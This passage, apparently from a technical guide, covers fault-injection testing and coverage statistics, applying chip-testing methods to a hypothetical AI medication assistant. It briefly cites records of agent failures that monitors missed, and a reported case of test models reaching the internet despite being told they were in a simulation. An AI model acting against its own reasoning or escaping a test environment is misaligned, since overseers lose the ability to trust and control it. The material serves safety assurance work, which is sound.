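| Stale patient record | 60 | 70% | 10% |
| Tool timeout | 100 | 5% | 70% |
| Corrupted output | 98 | 5% | 10% |
| Coverage | 87.0% (unweighted) | 69.9% | 94.8% |

The same 400 runs give a coverage figure of 70% at one hospital and 95% at the other. The unweighted 87% is right only for a hospital where the four classes are equally common or where another mix gives the same average.

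Injecting a chosen number of faults into each class, as in this example, is called stratified sampling. It guarantees that rare but important classes get enough runs. The standard error becomes

SE = √(Σ wᵢ² · cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) / nᵢ)

For hospital A, the margin of error is 3.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from stale records. Assigning about 335 of the 400 runs to stale records would cut it to about 2 points. That exact allocation should not be used, though, because it assigns no runs to timeouts based on only 100 clean runs.

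Exact bounds are harder to get from a stratified sample. Suppose all 400 runs had been clean. If the testers had drawn 400 faults at random in hospital A's proportions, they could claim coverage of at least 99.3% at 95% confidence. With 100 runs per class, they can claim only 97.9%, because 100 clean runs on stale records are compatible with a miss rate of almost 3%. Stale records make up 70% of the real faults, so 2.1% of all faults might still get through.

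Powell and his co-authors developed confidence regions, which bound the coverage of all the classes together without using the bell curve. Of the three statistics they considered, only one was practical to compute, and it was often more conservative than the other two. Cukier, Arlat and Powell's *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (1998) added Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with a prior distribution for the coverage. Their *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (1999) compared both approaches on hypothetical systems. An assessor who sees a bound on a weighted figure should ask which method produced it, since the simple binomial formula doesn't apply.

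Random sampling can also miss a part that is rare but fails often. Efody advises engineers to look for cell types whose failure rates are orders of magnitude above the rest and deliberately add them to the sample. Each result then has to be weighted by the failure rate it represents. Otherwise, the rare cell's effect on the coverage figure depends on how many extra runs engineers gave it.

Testers also need weights when they skip redundant injections. A flipped memory bit has no effect until the program reads it, so flips at any moment between a write and the next read have the same effect, and one injection can represent them all. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, give a small example in which eight injections determine the outcome for 108 combinations of bit and moment. If four of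 the eight cause a failure, the unweighted coverage is 50%. Each of those four represents seven moments, so 28 of the 108 combinations cause a failure and the weighted coverage is 74.1%. In one of their real test programs, coverage was 53.83% unweighted and 87.07% weighted.

### From 65% to 91% on a car chip

Cha and colleagues published enough counts from their campaign at Samsung and Siemens for a reader to recalculate the final coverage figure. They used an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip at high speed, to test the processor core and cache memory in the safety section of an automotive chip. The injected faults were permanent, with signals stuck at 0 or 1. They drew 4,782 faults at random from a list of 636,046, and the safety mechanisms detected 3,125 of them, or 65.35%. A library of self-test programs made about four in five of those detections, and error-correcting codes made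 most of the rest.

That left 1,657 undetected faults. Of these, 234 were in dead logic, which has no effect, and 79 reached an observed output. Another 616 were not visible at an output. The remaining 728 never took effect, and the engineers found no test input that would trigger them.

The engineers dropped the 728, along with five of the 616. They showed that some of the invisible faults were safe by formal analysis, a mathematical check of whether a signal can reach the outputs that matter, and classed others as safe by engineering judgement. In total, they classed 331 of the invisible faults and 10 of the 79 visible ones as safe, and counted the remaining 280 invisible and 69 visible faults as residual. The same 3,125 detections therefore give different coverage percentages, depending on which faults are included in the calculation.

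| Counted as covered | Counted in total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,125 detected | 4,782 sampled | 65.35% |
| 3,125 detected | 4,049 left after dropping 733 | 77.18% |
| 3,125 detected | 3,474 not judged safe | 89.95% |
| 3,700 detected or judged safe | 4,049 left after dropping 733 | 91.38% |

Cha and colleagues report the last figure. It is a valid form of ISO's single-point fault metric, which counts safe faults in the total, and it meets the 90% target for ASIL B. However, their results table also labels it as diagnostic coverage. The correct figure for the share of dangerous faults that the mechanisms catch is 89.95%.

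Both figures depend heavily on the 341 faults that the engineers moved into the safe class. If all of them were dangerous, 91.38% would drop to 82.96%. Just 56 misclassified faults, about one in six, would bring it below 90%. The paper gives only a total for the 341, so an assessor should first ask how many of them formal analysis proved safe and how many an engineer judged safe.

The metric also depends on how the 733 dropped faults are classified. It would be 77.4% if they were all dangerous and undetected, and 92.7% if they were all safe. Dropping them is reasonable if nothing can trigger them in the finished product, but the engineers established only that none of their test inputs triggered them.

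Cha and colleagues report a margin of error of ±1.293 points without giving a confidence level, but the number matches the standard formula for 4,049 faults with p = 0.5 and 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the margin would be 1.54 points, and the lower bound would fall from 90.09% to 89.84%, just under the target. Using the measured proportion instead of p = 0.5 would narrow the 95% margin to 0.86 points. All of these margins are much smaller than the 8.4 points that came from reclassifying faults, which no sampling formula covers.

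The average also doesn't show how detection varied between parts of the processor. Among its 13 sub-blocks, the initial detection rate was as high as 76%, but in two small ones the mechanisms detected 0 of 40 and 0 of 48 faults. The paper gives the final classes only for the whole sample, so those faults may have been safe or impossible to trigger, or the two sub-blocks may be unprotected. Together, these sub-blocks hold under 2% of the faults, so they barely affect the total.

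The result also does not cover the whole safety section. The engineers built their fault lists around safety-critical points that already had a safety mechanism, but a fault at an unprotected point would count against the metric as a single-point fault. The 91.38% also excludes the bus, which has more than twice as many registers as the processor and cache. The bus's protection detected 3.27% of faults in a first test, 5.50% in a second and 9.80% in a third. Detection rose because the engineers improved the test inputs, while the protection itself did not change.

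### Samples that disagree by seven points

In *Methodology for Efficient Fault Injection using Random Sampling* (2024), Garg and Sonavane argued that engineers should sample faults in proportion to failure rates. They drew three simple random samples of about 3,600 faults from a chip with some 40 million, then three more in which the number of faults sampled from each part of the chip was proportional to that part's failure rate.

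| Sampling method | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | 86.80% | 84.72% | 79.72% |
| By failure rate | 95.83% | 93.67% | 92.11% |

The stated margin is ±1.19 points, but coverage in the three simple random samples differs by up to 7.08 points. With 3,600 faults per sample and coverage near 84%, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The probability of a spread this wide by chance alone is far below one in a trillion. Garg and Sonavane attribute the spread to an uneven distribution of faults over the parts of the chip. But the binomial formula already accounts for chance variation in which parts a random sample hits, so either the samples weren't random draws from one list or something else changed between them, such as the test inputs.

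Sharma and colleagues, at Samsung and Siemens, drew three samples of 4,800 faults from one memory block of a neural processing unit, a chip section that runs AI models. The samples gave figures of 74.6%, 73.5% and 74.78%. Chance would produce at least that much scatter about three times in ten, so the samples agree as well as the theory predicts. As a sensible precaution, the team used the lowest figure as its starting point.

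On the basis that Cha and colleagues used, the margin for 3,600 faults should be ±1.37, not ±1.19. They reported ±1.19 for 4,782 faults. The number of detections in the first sample, 3,125, also matches theirs, although their total was 4,782 faults and their fault list was a different size. There may be an innocent explanation, such as text and figures carried over as an illustration, but an assessor would still need the fault logs before relying on the margin or the detection count.

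The samples drawn by failure rate show coverage about ten points higher. Better tests probably explain much of this gain, though Garg and Sonavane credit the sampling method. Weighting can change the average, but it doesn't change the coverage of each part. In the first of these samples, the display section had 75% coverage, and every other part had at least 89.5%. Under the same tests, simple sampling of the same chip could give 79.72% only if the display section contained at least two-thirds of all the faults, which is hard to believe of a part with 3% of the failure rate. The coverage of the parts themselves must therefore have risen, and Garg and Sonavane mention "targeted stimulus" for each part.

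The detected faults in that first sample don't add up to the stated total of 3,450 either. The counts for its parts are 850, 401, 1,040, 197, 396, 81, 204 and 201, which sum to 3,370. Using that sum lowers the coverage from 95.83% to 93.61%. It would also bring the three samples within 1.6 points of one another, much closer to the variation expected from chance.

Finally, Garg and Sonavane explain that the failure rates they used as weights were scaled for illustration and do not describe the actual chip. (Their first table gives a total of 155, but its parts add up to 165, the total in a later table.) Sampling by failure rate is still sound and follows from the work of Arlat's group. But a percentage calculated with these weights cannot serve as the coverage of a product. The comparison also cannot show how much the method helped, because the tests changed along with the method.

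### Raising coverage with harmless faults

Harmless faults on a fault list can inflate measured coverage, much as harmless components inflate ISO's single-point fault metric. Schirmeier and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that stores the two letters of "Hi" in memory and prints them. It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a bit can flip in 8 × 16 = 128 ways. In 48 of them, the flip changes a letter after it is stored and before it is read, and the program prints the wrong text. If every harmless outcome counts as a success, coverage is 1 − 48/128 = 62.5%.

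They then added four do-nothing instructions at the start, so the program now runs for 12 cycles and a bit can flip in 192 ways. The 64 new flips are all harmless because the letters aren't in memory yet. The same 48 flips still spoil the output, but coverage is now 1 − 48/192 = 75%. Adding more idle instructions would bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

Excluding faults that the program never reads does not solve the problem. Schirmeier and colleagues show this by replacing the idle instructions with ones that read the memory and discard the value, so that the program does read the flipped bits. The figure returns to 75%, although the program is no safer.

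The same thing happened with a real protection scheme. In earlier work, the researchers had added checksums and duplicate copies of data to test programs for a small operating system. Coverage for one program, SYNC2, rose from 87.07% to 98.76%. However, the protected version took 32 times as long to run and used almost twice as much memory, which made the fault space 61 times larger. The share of bit flips that caused a failure fell only by a factor of about ten, so the number of harmful flips rose almost sixfold. If every bit is equally likely to flip in every cycle, the protection made a failure almost six times as likely per run. Coverage for a second program, BIN_SEM2, rose from 87.97% to 99.99%, and its number of harmful flips fell by a factor of about 1,600. The coverage percentages alone suggest that both programs improved.

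Schirmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing programs by the estimated number of failures over the whole fault space:

F = w · (failures in the sample) / (injections in the sample)

where w is the size of the fault space. Harmless faults drop out of the comparison, because they add to w and to the sample in proportion. The recommendation is about comparing programs under random memory flips, and coverage is still usable for describing one mechanism against a fixed list of dangerous faults. Comparing published results is difficult in any case. Wang, Thunig and Schirmeier (2024), in *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite*, point out that the field has no agreed set of test programs, so researchers borrow them from other areas.

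An AI developer could unintentionally dilute a result in this way. Suppose testers swap 100 documents in the medication assistant. In 40 cases, the wrong sheet still leads to the right dose. The other 60 produce a dangerous dose, and the checker catches 48. Coverage of the dangerous faults is 48/60, or 80%. If the testers score every run that ends without harm as a success, they get 88%. If they add another 100 swaps between sheets with identical dosing instructions, they get 94%, even though the checker still misses the same 12 dangerous doses.

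## Listing faults for an AI product and allowing for the ones missed

Measured coverage describes only the faults testers listed. Chip engineers can generate this list from the circuit design, but an AI developer has to build it from the hazard analysis, records of past failures and a fair amount of guesswork, and should then estimate how much it leaves out.

### From a hazard to a fault list

The medication assistant's hazard is a wrong dose shown without a warning, and the developer can work backwards from it to its causes. The nurse sees no warning if the checker passes a wrong draft, if the warning is lost on its way to the display, or if the dose changes after the check. The checker passes a wrong draft if the dose is within the permitted range or if the table of ranges is wrong. The developer keeps tracing causes until she reaches things a tester can alter.

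Even this short search finds two faults missing from her original four classes: a lost warning and a wrong entry in the checker's table. Neither does harm until the model also drafts a wrong dose, so both can stay latent for months, and testers have to inject each one together with a wrong draft. If the developer decides not to test a branch, she should keep it on the list with her reason so that an assessor can see she didn't overlook it.

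Each entry should be specific enough for another team to repeat the injection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing groups of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. The tool can inject a fault when an agent calls the model, calls a tool, or sends or receives a message. Each rule specifies where to inject the fault, under what conditions (such as the phase of work or the sending agent), and what action to take. The tool also marks the injection in the log, so testers can compare the faulty run with a normal one step by step.

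The table extends this to six places in the medication assistant. Its memory row assumes a later version that keeps notes between requests.

| Place | Example | What the fault model must specify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved data | The sheet for the injectable form replaces the one for tablets | How testers chose the pair, and whether a second search returns the right sheet |
| Model output | 2.5 mg turns into 25 mg | The size of the change, whether it comes before or after the checker, and whether the model's explanation changes to match |
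| Tool result | The laboratory service returns last year's kidney result | Whether the agent gets an error, silence or a plausible wrong value, and whether a retry works |
| Message | The checker's warning never reaches the display | The sender and receiver, whether the message is lost, late or altered, and whether the sender notices |
| Memory | A saved note gives another patient's weight | When the wrong note goes in, how much later the model reads it, and whether anything overwrites it |
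| Configuration | The checker loads the adult dose table on a children's ward | The setting, its wrong value, and every component that shares it |

Existing tools make some of these faults much easier to inject than others. Of the 14 faults in Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool, four are delays, five raise an error such as a timeout, and the rest drop, shorten or garble something. None replaces a correct laboratory value with a plausible wrong one, although users can add such actions. Yu and colleagues found that injection tools covered seven of nine types of failure in AI services, but not defective code or configuration faults. A team that takes its fault list from a tool will therefore test mostly faults that are easy to notice.

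Memory and configuration faults can occur without anyone making a mistake during operation. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns violate the requirements of agents that are otherwise running correctly. An agent losing its notes in a restart is an obvious candidate for the fault list. Memory loss is also one of the 15 fault types in MAS-FIRE, an injection framework that Meiklejohn (2026) summarises in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

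### Faults that nobody can count

Once chip engineers have chosen a fault model, they can count the faults it includes, such as the 21 double flips in the memory word or the 636,046 faults on Cha's list. They can then sample from that set.

Parts of an AI product allow the same treatment. If the hospital's store holds 2,000 information sheets and the fault is "a different sheet reaches the model", there are 2,000 × 1,999 possible swaps, or about four million, and testers can sample them at random. But a real retriever might also return an outdated version or half a sheet, which this count leaves out. The model's own wrong outputs can't be counted this way, because no rule generates every dose and explanation that is wrong but plausible enough for a nurse to accept. Changing words at random doesn't help, because it produces mostly gibberish. Testers therefore can't calculate what fraction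 of all wrong outputs they have covered.

Unforeseen surroundings make the problem worse. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in open work yards. If the engineers don't know about some type of moving object there, the robots may follow their specification exactly and still swerve the wrong way.

The remedy is to claim coverage only for a defined population of faults, such as swaps between sheets in the store on a given date. Faults outside that population need a different kind of evidence.

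### Injecting effects instead of causes

Injecting an effect, as in the document swap, can cover many causes at once, even unknown ones, because the checker has no access to the history of a draft. Whether 25 mg comes from a formatting bug, a misread sheet or a failing server, the check gives the same result. In symbols, with v standing for whatever reaches the checker:

P(caught | cause) = Σ P(v | cause) · P(caught | v)

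Fault injection measures the last factor. The cause affects only how often each value v occurs, so an unknown cause does not weaken the argument as long as testers have tested the values it produces.

Weak evidence from one small program supports the shortcut for conventional software. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, describe a 1996 experiment by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse on a C program of about 1,000 lines with 12 real faults. In that experiment, 85% of the wrong internal states produced by artificial code changes were also produced by the real faults. The artificial changes also reproduced every failure that the real faults caused.

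The formula fails if the cause of a fault also affects the safety mechanism. Suppose one pharmacy database supplies both the information sheets and the checker's table. A wrong dose in the database then appears in both, so the checker approves it. A tester who alters only the sheet leaves the table correct, so the checker gives a warning and the tester records a success.

Changing a model's output is a poor substitute for a real fault if the safety mechanism also uses information that the tester left unchanged. Suppose the developer adds a second language model that reviews the first model's draft together with its explanation. The tester changes 2.5 mg to 25 mg in the draft, but the explanation still gives 2.5 mg, and the reviewing model detects the contradiction. If the first model had really misread the dose, its explanation would have matched its draft. The injected fault is therefore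 easier to catch than the real one, and measured coverage comes out too high.

Records of real agent failures contain both situations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failed runs of agent systems to their origins. In 44 runs, a check had approved something wrong. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these, an invented fact in another 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. When a handoff corrupts the task itself, the checking agent may approve a good answer to the wrong question. Injecting a fault only into the answer doesn't imitate this, because the checking agent still has the correct question.

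### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers have tested this question most thoroughly on ordinary software. The faults that matter there are those that remain after testing, since developers fix the others before release. Natella and Cotroneo (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems with a leading injection method. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative because the systems' existing regression tests consistently caught them. The share also varied between files and functions. It was much lower in an earlier experiment. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010), in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, injected over 40,000 faults into a database system and judged that 15% would not realistically escape testing, so the size of the problem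 depends on the system.

AI developers can copy a filter that both studies suggest, removing an injected fault from the list if their routine tests always catch it. Otherwise, a campaign full of easy faults may overstate what the safety mechanism contributes by counting faults that would never have reached it.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small artificial change, such as a different operator or a deleted statement. For each bug, they compared the project's tests with and without a test that exposes the bug. If the added test caught mutants the other tests missed, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants.

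That was true of 73% of the bugs. Better rules for making mutants could have imitated 32 of the other 95. The researchers found no suitable rule for the remaining 63, of which 37 involved a wrong algorithm. Small local changes are poor imitations of the faults that result when a programmer misunderstands the problem, and many of an AI product's faults are more like those.

The 73% is less reassuring given that it took about 640 mutants per bug. Where the extra test ran no new code, it caught only about two additional mutants on average, so a mutant picked at random had roughly a 0.3% chance of representing the bug. Papadakis and colleagues, using C programs as well as Java ones, likewise found that fewer than 1% of mutants represented the behaviour of real faults. They also disputed Just and colleagues' finding that tests which catch more mutants catch more real bugs, because a larger set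 of tests catches more of both and the correlation was weak between sets of equal size. The tests with the highest mutant scores still found significantly more real bugs, so mutants are useful for improving tests even if the score is a poor measure of test quality.

Information about real failures can make injected faults match real bugs considerably better. *iBiR* (2020) describes a method that uses bug reports to choose what to inject and where. With 100 injected faults, the method matched real bugs in 36% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary mutants.

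For the medication assistant, the equivalent of a random mutant is a random swap of two sheets. If a vaccine's sheet replaces a blood-pressure tablet's, the drafted dose will probably be absurd and the checker will catch it. A real retriever is more likely to confuse two forms of the same drug, and the wrong dose may well fall within the permitted range. The developer could run the retriever on several thousand past requests, ask a pharmacist to mark the wrong sheets, and inject those swaps. This takes more work than random swapping, but the resulting coverage figure would be relevant to use on the wards.

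### Records of real agent failures

Until a product has its own incident history, the developer has to rely on published data. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known collection of failure modes, MAST. They developed 14 modes from 150 traces (step-by-step logs), then applied them to more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. According to Meiklejohn's summary, the most common modes were repeating a step (15.7%), acting contrary to one's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%).

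MAST modes are mostly failures, whereas testers inject faults. Wang and colleagues found that a mode doesn't identify the fault behind it, because each of the ten common modes in their sample came from at least four different combinations of stage and affected part. They therefore recorded where each failed run first went wrong.

| Where the run first went wrong | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
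| Invented fact, result or input | 25 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| Fault in an external system | 1 |

Only eight of the 95 runs began to go wrong in a tool or an external system, the category that includes timeouts and error messages. In 75, the agent itself made a bad decision, invented something or misread the information it had. Testers can imitate these faults by rewriting the model's output, and two findings can help make the imitation realistic. In the larger of the two trace collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, so an injection into the final answer misses most of the effects of a real fault. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so an injection that removes all such evidence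 makes the test harder than most real cases.

The counts are less reliable than they appear. Claude, a language model, assigned the categories from written instructions, and Wang and colleagues had no human check of them. Claude's choice of the first faulty step was within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the runs that had both, although the two labels measure slightly different things. The runs were also all question-answering or programming tasks in closed test environments, and none involved a hospital or a similar setting.

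Failure frequencies also change with the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep private information. According to the paper, step repetition, the most common MAST mode, doesn't arise in such teams because it requires a shared process. Other failures in these teams have no MAST counterpart. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent systems, found that different language models fail in characteristically different ways, even in similar systems.

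The source of the records matters too. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures in the research literature with those on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and warns that the differences may reflect how visible failures are rather than how often they occur. Some failures are hardly visible anywhere. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects 22 incident reports from an agent system in daily use. In each incident, every monitor showed normal operation, and people discovered the problem hours to months later.

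Records of failed runs also omit the faults that systems survived. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of language models that debate a question over several rounds. In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but a persistently wrong framing of the question appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. A developer who bases her mix of injected faults on failures alone will overweight the faults her system handles badly and underestimate its coverage.

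The best source for a product's fault list is its own log from a supervised trial. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system are often limited in kind and tend to recur. If so, a few months of incidents at one hospital may be more useful than a much larger collection from other systems, at least until the model changes.

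### Estimating how many faults remain unfound

Error seeding estimates how many faults a search has missed. Somebody plants known faults in a copy of the product, and testers who don't know where they are look for faults of any kind. The share of planted faults they find is an estimate of the share of real faults they find.

Suppose a colleague plants 100 faults in the assistant's document store, dose table and settings. The testers find 80 of them and also 24 real faults. If they found 80% of the real faults too, there were 24 / 0.8 = 30 in total, and 6 remain. The general formula is

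N = n / (r · s/S)

where N is the total number of real faults, n is the number found, s/S is the share of planted faults found, and r is how easy real faults are to find compared with planted ones. The answer of 30 assumes r = 1. If real faults are only half as easy to find, the testers found 40% of them. The total is then 60, and 36 remain. Chance alone gives the estimate of 6 a standard error of about 3, which is small next to the effect of r.

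Nobody knows r in advance, and research on conventional software doesn't settle whether it is above or below 1. Natella and Cotroneo's automatically generated faults were often easier to find than the bugs that survive testing, which suggests a value below 1. In Andrews (2005), faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, which suggests a value above 1. If r were 1.2, the testers would have found 96% of the real faults, and one would remain. A safety case should therefore give the result for several values of r and explain which are credible.

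Fault seeding also needs faults that people can count. A wrong row in a dose table is one fault, but a model's tendency to confuse similar drug names has no clear boundary. The planted faults mustn't hide the real ones. The product has to stay the same, because a change such as a new dose table can bring faults that the old search couldn't have found. Seeding gives no information about types of fault that nobody thought to plant or look for.

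For unknown types, a different estimate is available. The Good–Turing method uses a log of incidents sorted by type and needs only two numbers:

P(next incident is of an unseen type) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of incidents and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If the assistant's log contains 2,000 incidents and 14 types appear once each, the estimated chance that the next incident is of a new type is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. Those 14 incidents are the only ones whose type would have been new to someone who had seen the other 1,999, so the next incident should be of a new type about equally often.

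At that rate, about 14 of the next 2,000 incidents would be of types missing from the current log. The estimated rate has a standard error of at least 0.2 percentage points. It doesn't measure how harmful those incidents would be or whether the checker would catch them, and their effect on risk depends on both.

The estimate depends on how finely people divide incidents into types. It would be 100% if every incident counted as its own type, and 0% if "wrong dose" were the only type. Pitre and colleagues' data show a milder version of this effect. Annotators described the failures in 200 debates in their own words, before seeing the researchers' categories. Of the errors they identified, 1.9% fitted none of the six broad categories, but 6.6% fitted none of the detailed ones. The developer should settle the categories before counting, and make them fine enough that incidents of one type would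 call for the same injection.

Finding rare types of failure also takes large samples. In Pitre and colleagues' collection of 3,211 failed debates, a sample of 50 recovered 80.8% of the 26 detailed labels, a sample of 500 recovered 95.4%, and a sample of 2,000 recovered 99.2%. The labels were derived from the same collection, so these percentages don't account for types of failure missing from it.

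Good–Turing assumes that incidents are independent draws from an unchanging mix. If one server outage produces 500 similar incidents, they aren't independent and should be counted as one. That leaves 1,501 incidents in the example and raises the estimate to 0.9%. An attacker who looks for an untried method violates the assumption more seriously, because the past frequency of new methods doesn't predict whether the attacker's next method will be new.

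A product update can suddenly change the mix of incidents. Suppose the developer replaces the language model, and five of the next 200 incidents are of types never seen before. At the old rate of 0.7%, the developer would expect between one and two. Five or more would occur by chance in only about one in 70 sets of 200 incidents, so the old estimate probably no longer applies. The developer should start a new log after each major change and use the old one only as a source of faults to inject.

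The method fails without any such warning when people miss incidents or put them in the wrong category. Wang and colleagues found an example in Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs in which people had labelled the agent responsible for each failure. In 26 of 58 hand-built runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. For 21 of the 25, the labels named a different agent as responsible. The filter crash affected almost half of the hand-built runs but had no category of its own, so no calculation based on those labels could have revealed it.

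Assumptions about the product's surroundings can also fail unnoticed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a misconfigured test setup had connected models to the internet in some of its security tests, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Planting faults inside the product would not have exposed this error, because it lay in the environment, which everyone took as given. The developer can add such assumptions to the fault list and check them directly. For example, before each run, a script inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address and stop the campaign if it succeeds. The medication assistant's testers would need a similar check that their copy of the display has no connection to a live ward.

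## Running and scoring injections when inputs are open-ended

Whether a safety mechanism catches a fault can depend on what the user asked. Suppose a nurse requests tablets and the tester swaps in the sheet for the injectable form of the same drug, which lists a dose of 0.5 mg per kilogram. The checker's table permits up to 30 mg. For a patient who weighs 80 kg, the model drafts 40 mg and the checker warns the nurse. For a patient who weighs 50 kg, the model drafts 25 mg and the nurse sees no warning, although the correct dose was 10 mg. Measured coverage therefore depends on both the set of faults and the workload.

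### Coverage as an average over faults and questions

The choice of input can have a large effect on the results even in a very simple program. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson tested a processor for spacecraft while it sorted seven numbers. They injected 4,000 single bit flips for each of 25 starting orders. The share of flips that led to a wrong result that the processor's checks missed was 7.80% with one order and 13.67% with another. The margins of error were about one percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap. The starting order affects how long the program spends in each part of its code and what data it holds, and the checks catch a damaged memory address more often than a damaged number.

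Arlat's group allowed for this by defining coverage over pairs of a fault and the system's activity. For an AI product, the activity is mostly the user's question:

c = Σ P(f, x) · h(f, x)

The sum runs over all pairs of a dangerous fault f and a question x. P(f, x) is that pair's share of the dangerous faults in real use, and h(f, x) is the probability that the product detects or corrects the fault on that question. h(f, x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, because a language model may draft a different answer to the same question each time.

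Testers have to sample each question together with the retrieval mistake it led to. A retriever mostly returns a wrong sheet when the nurse asks about a drug with a similar name or several forms. If testers combine real questions and real retrieval mistakes at random, the combinations will be unrealistic.

Even a good sample of questions describes only the kind of use it came from. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put this limit into the calculation. They assume that the product fails on every input outside its intended scope, since nobody can test a representative sample of those, and that every wrongly scored run hides a failure:

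miss rate in use ≤ (m + e)(1 − u) + u

Here m is the miss rate in the test, e is the share of runs the testers scored wrongly, and u is the share of real inputs outside the scope. If the assistant misses 6% of wrong documents, testers score 1% of runs wrongly, and 2% of the relevant requests come from a ward nobody sampled, the miss rate could be 8.9%, before any allowance for sampling error. Estimating u usually requires some expert judgement, because the test sample contains no information about it.

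Scoring mistakes matter most when the target is strict. In Kläs and colleagues' example, a detector may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, and the developer wants 99.99% confidence. With perfect labels, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 images. If 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

### Matched runs and separate scores

The tester runs each question twice, once normally and once with the fault, keeping the patient, software version and settings the same. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested their injection tool this way, running 30 programming tasks five times each per condition. The normal run shows whether the assistant would have given a wrong dose anyway. It also exposes false alarms, which matter because a checker that warned about every dose would have perfect coverage in the faulted runs, but nurses would soon ignore it.

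Next, the tester should confirm that the fault took effect by reading the text the model received. A mark in the log shows that the injection tool acted, but the altered sheet may not have reached the model, for instance because the software used a stored copy of the original. The tester can then assign each run to one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the tester finds | Place in the coverage figure |
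| --- | --- | --- |
| Not applied | The altered data never reached its target | Left out, but counted in the report |
| Harmless | The dose is right, and nothing reacted to the fault | Left out, but counted in the report |
| Detected | The nurse sees a warning, or the assistant declines to give a dose | Handled |
| Corrected | A component rejects the bad data, and the nurse sees the right dose | Handled |
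| Missed | The nurse sees a wrong dose without a warning | Missed |

The difference between "harmless" and "corrected" is the hardest to judge. Arlat and colleagues had the same difficulty with computers that seemed to tolerate an error without detecting it. Either the error was still hidden somewhere, or a mechanism that nobody was observing had removed it. Such ambiguous runs may be common with a language model, because it can ignore a wrong sheet if it learned about the drug in training. If there are many, the developer should calculate coverage both with and without them.

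In a larger campaign on a later version of the medication assistant, testers score 500 injections of each class. These results are also invented. The testers choose questions where the fault leads to a wrong dose unless something intervenes, and they replace each harmless run with another run of the same question. Pharmacists check every result.

| Fault class | Handled | Missed | Measured coverage |
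| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong document | 470 | 30 | 94.0% |
| Stale patient record | 430 | 70 | 86.0% |
| Tool timeout | 499 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Corrupted output | 490 | 10 | 98.0% |
| All classes pooled | 1,889 | 111 | 94.45% |

The pooled figure is unweighted, so each hospital would still have to reweight it for its own mix of faults.

### How much repeated runs are worth

For wrong documents, the usual bell-curve formula, which treats the 500 runs as independent, gives a 95% margin of ±2.1 points around 94%. But if the testers ran each of 50 questions ten times, runs of the same question would share a patient, a drug and a wrong sheet, so their results would tend to agree.

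The intraclass correlation r measures this agreement. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions and not from differences between repeats. With n questions and T repeats of each, the effective sample size is

n_eff = nT / (1 + (T − 1) · r)

If r is 0.3, the 500 runs give as much information as about 135 independent runs (500/3.7), and the margin grows to ±4.0 points. Spreading the same 500 runs over more questions would narrow the margin.

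| Design, with r = 0.3 | Effective sample size | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 questions, one run each | 500 | ±2.1 points |
| 250 questions, two runs each | 385 | ±2.4 points |
| 100 questions, five runs each | 227 | ±3.1 points |
| 50 questions, ten runs each | 135 | ±4.0 points |

With only 50 questions, even an unlimited number of repeats would leave a margin of ±3.6 points.

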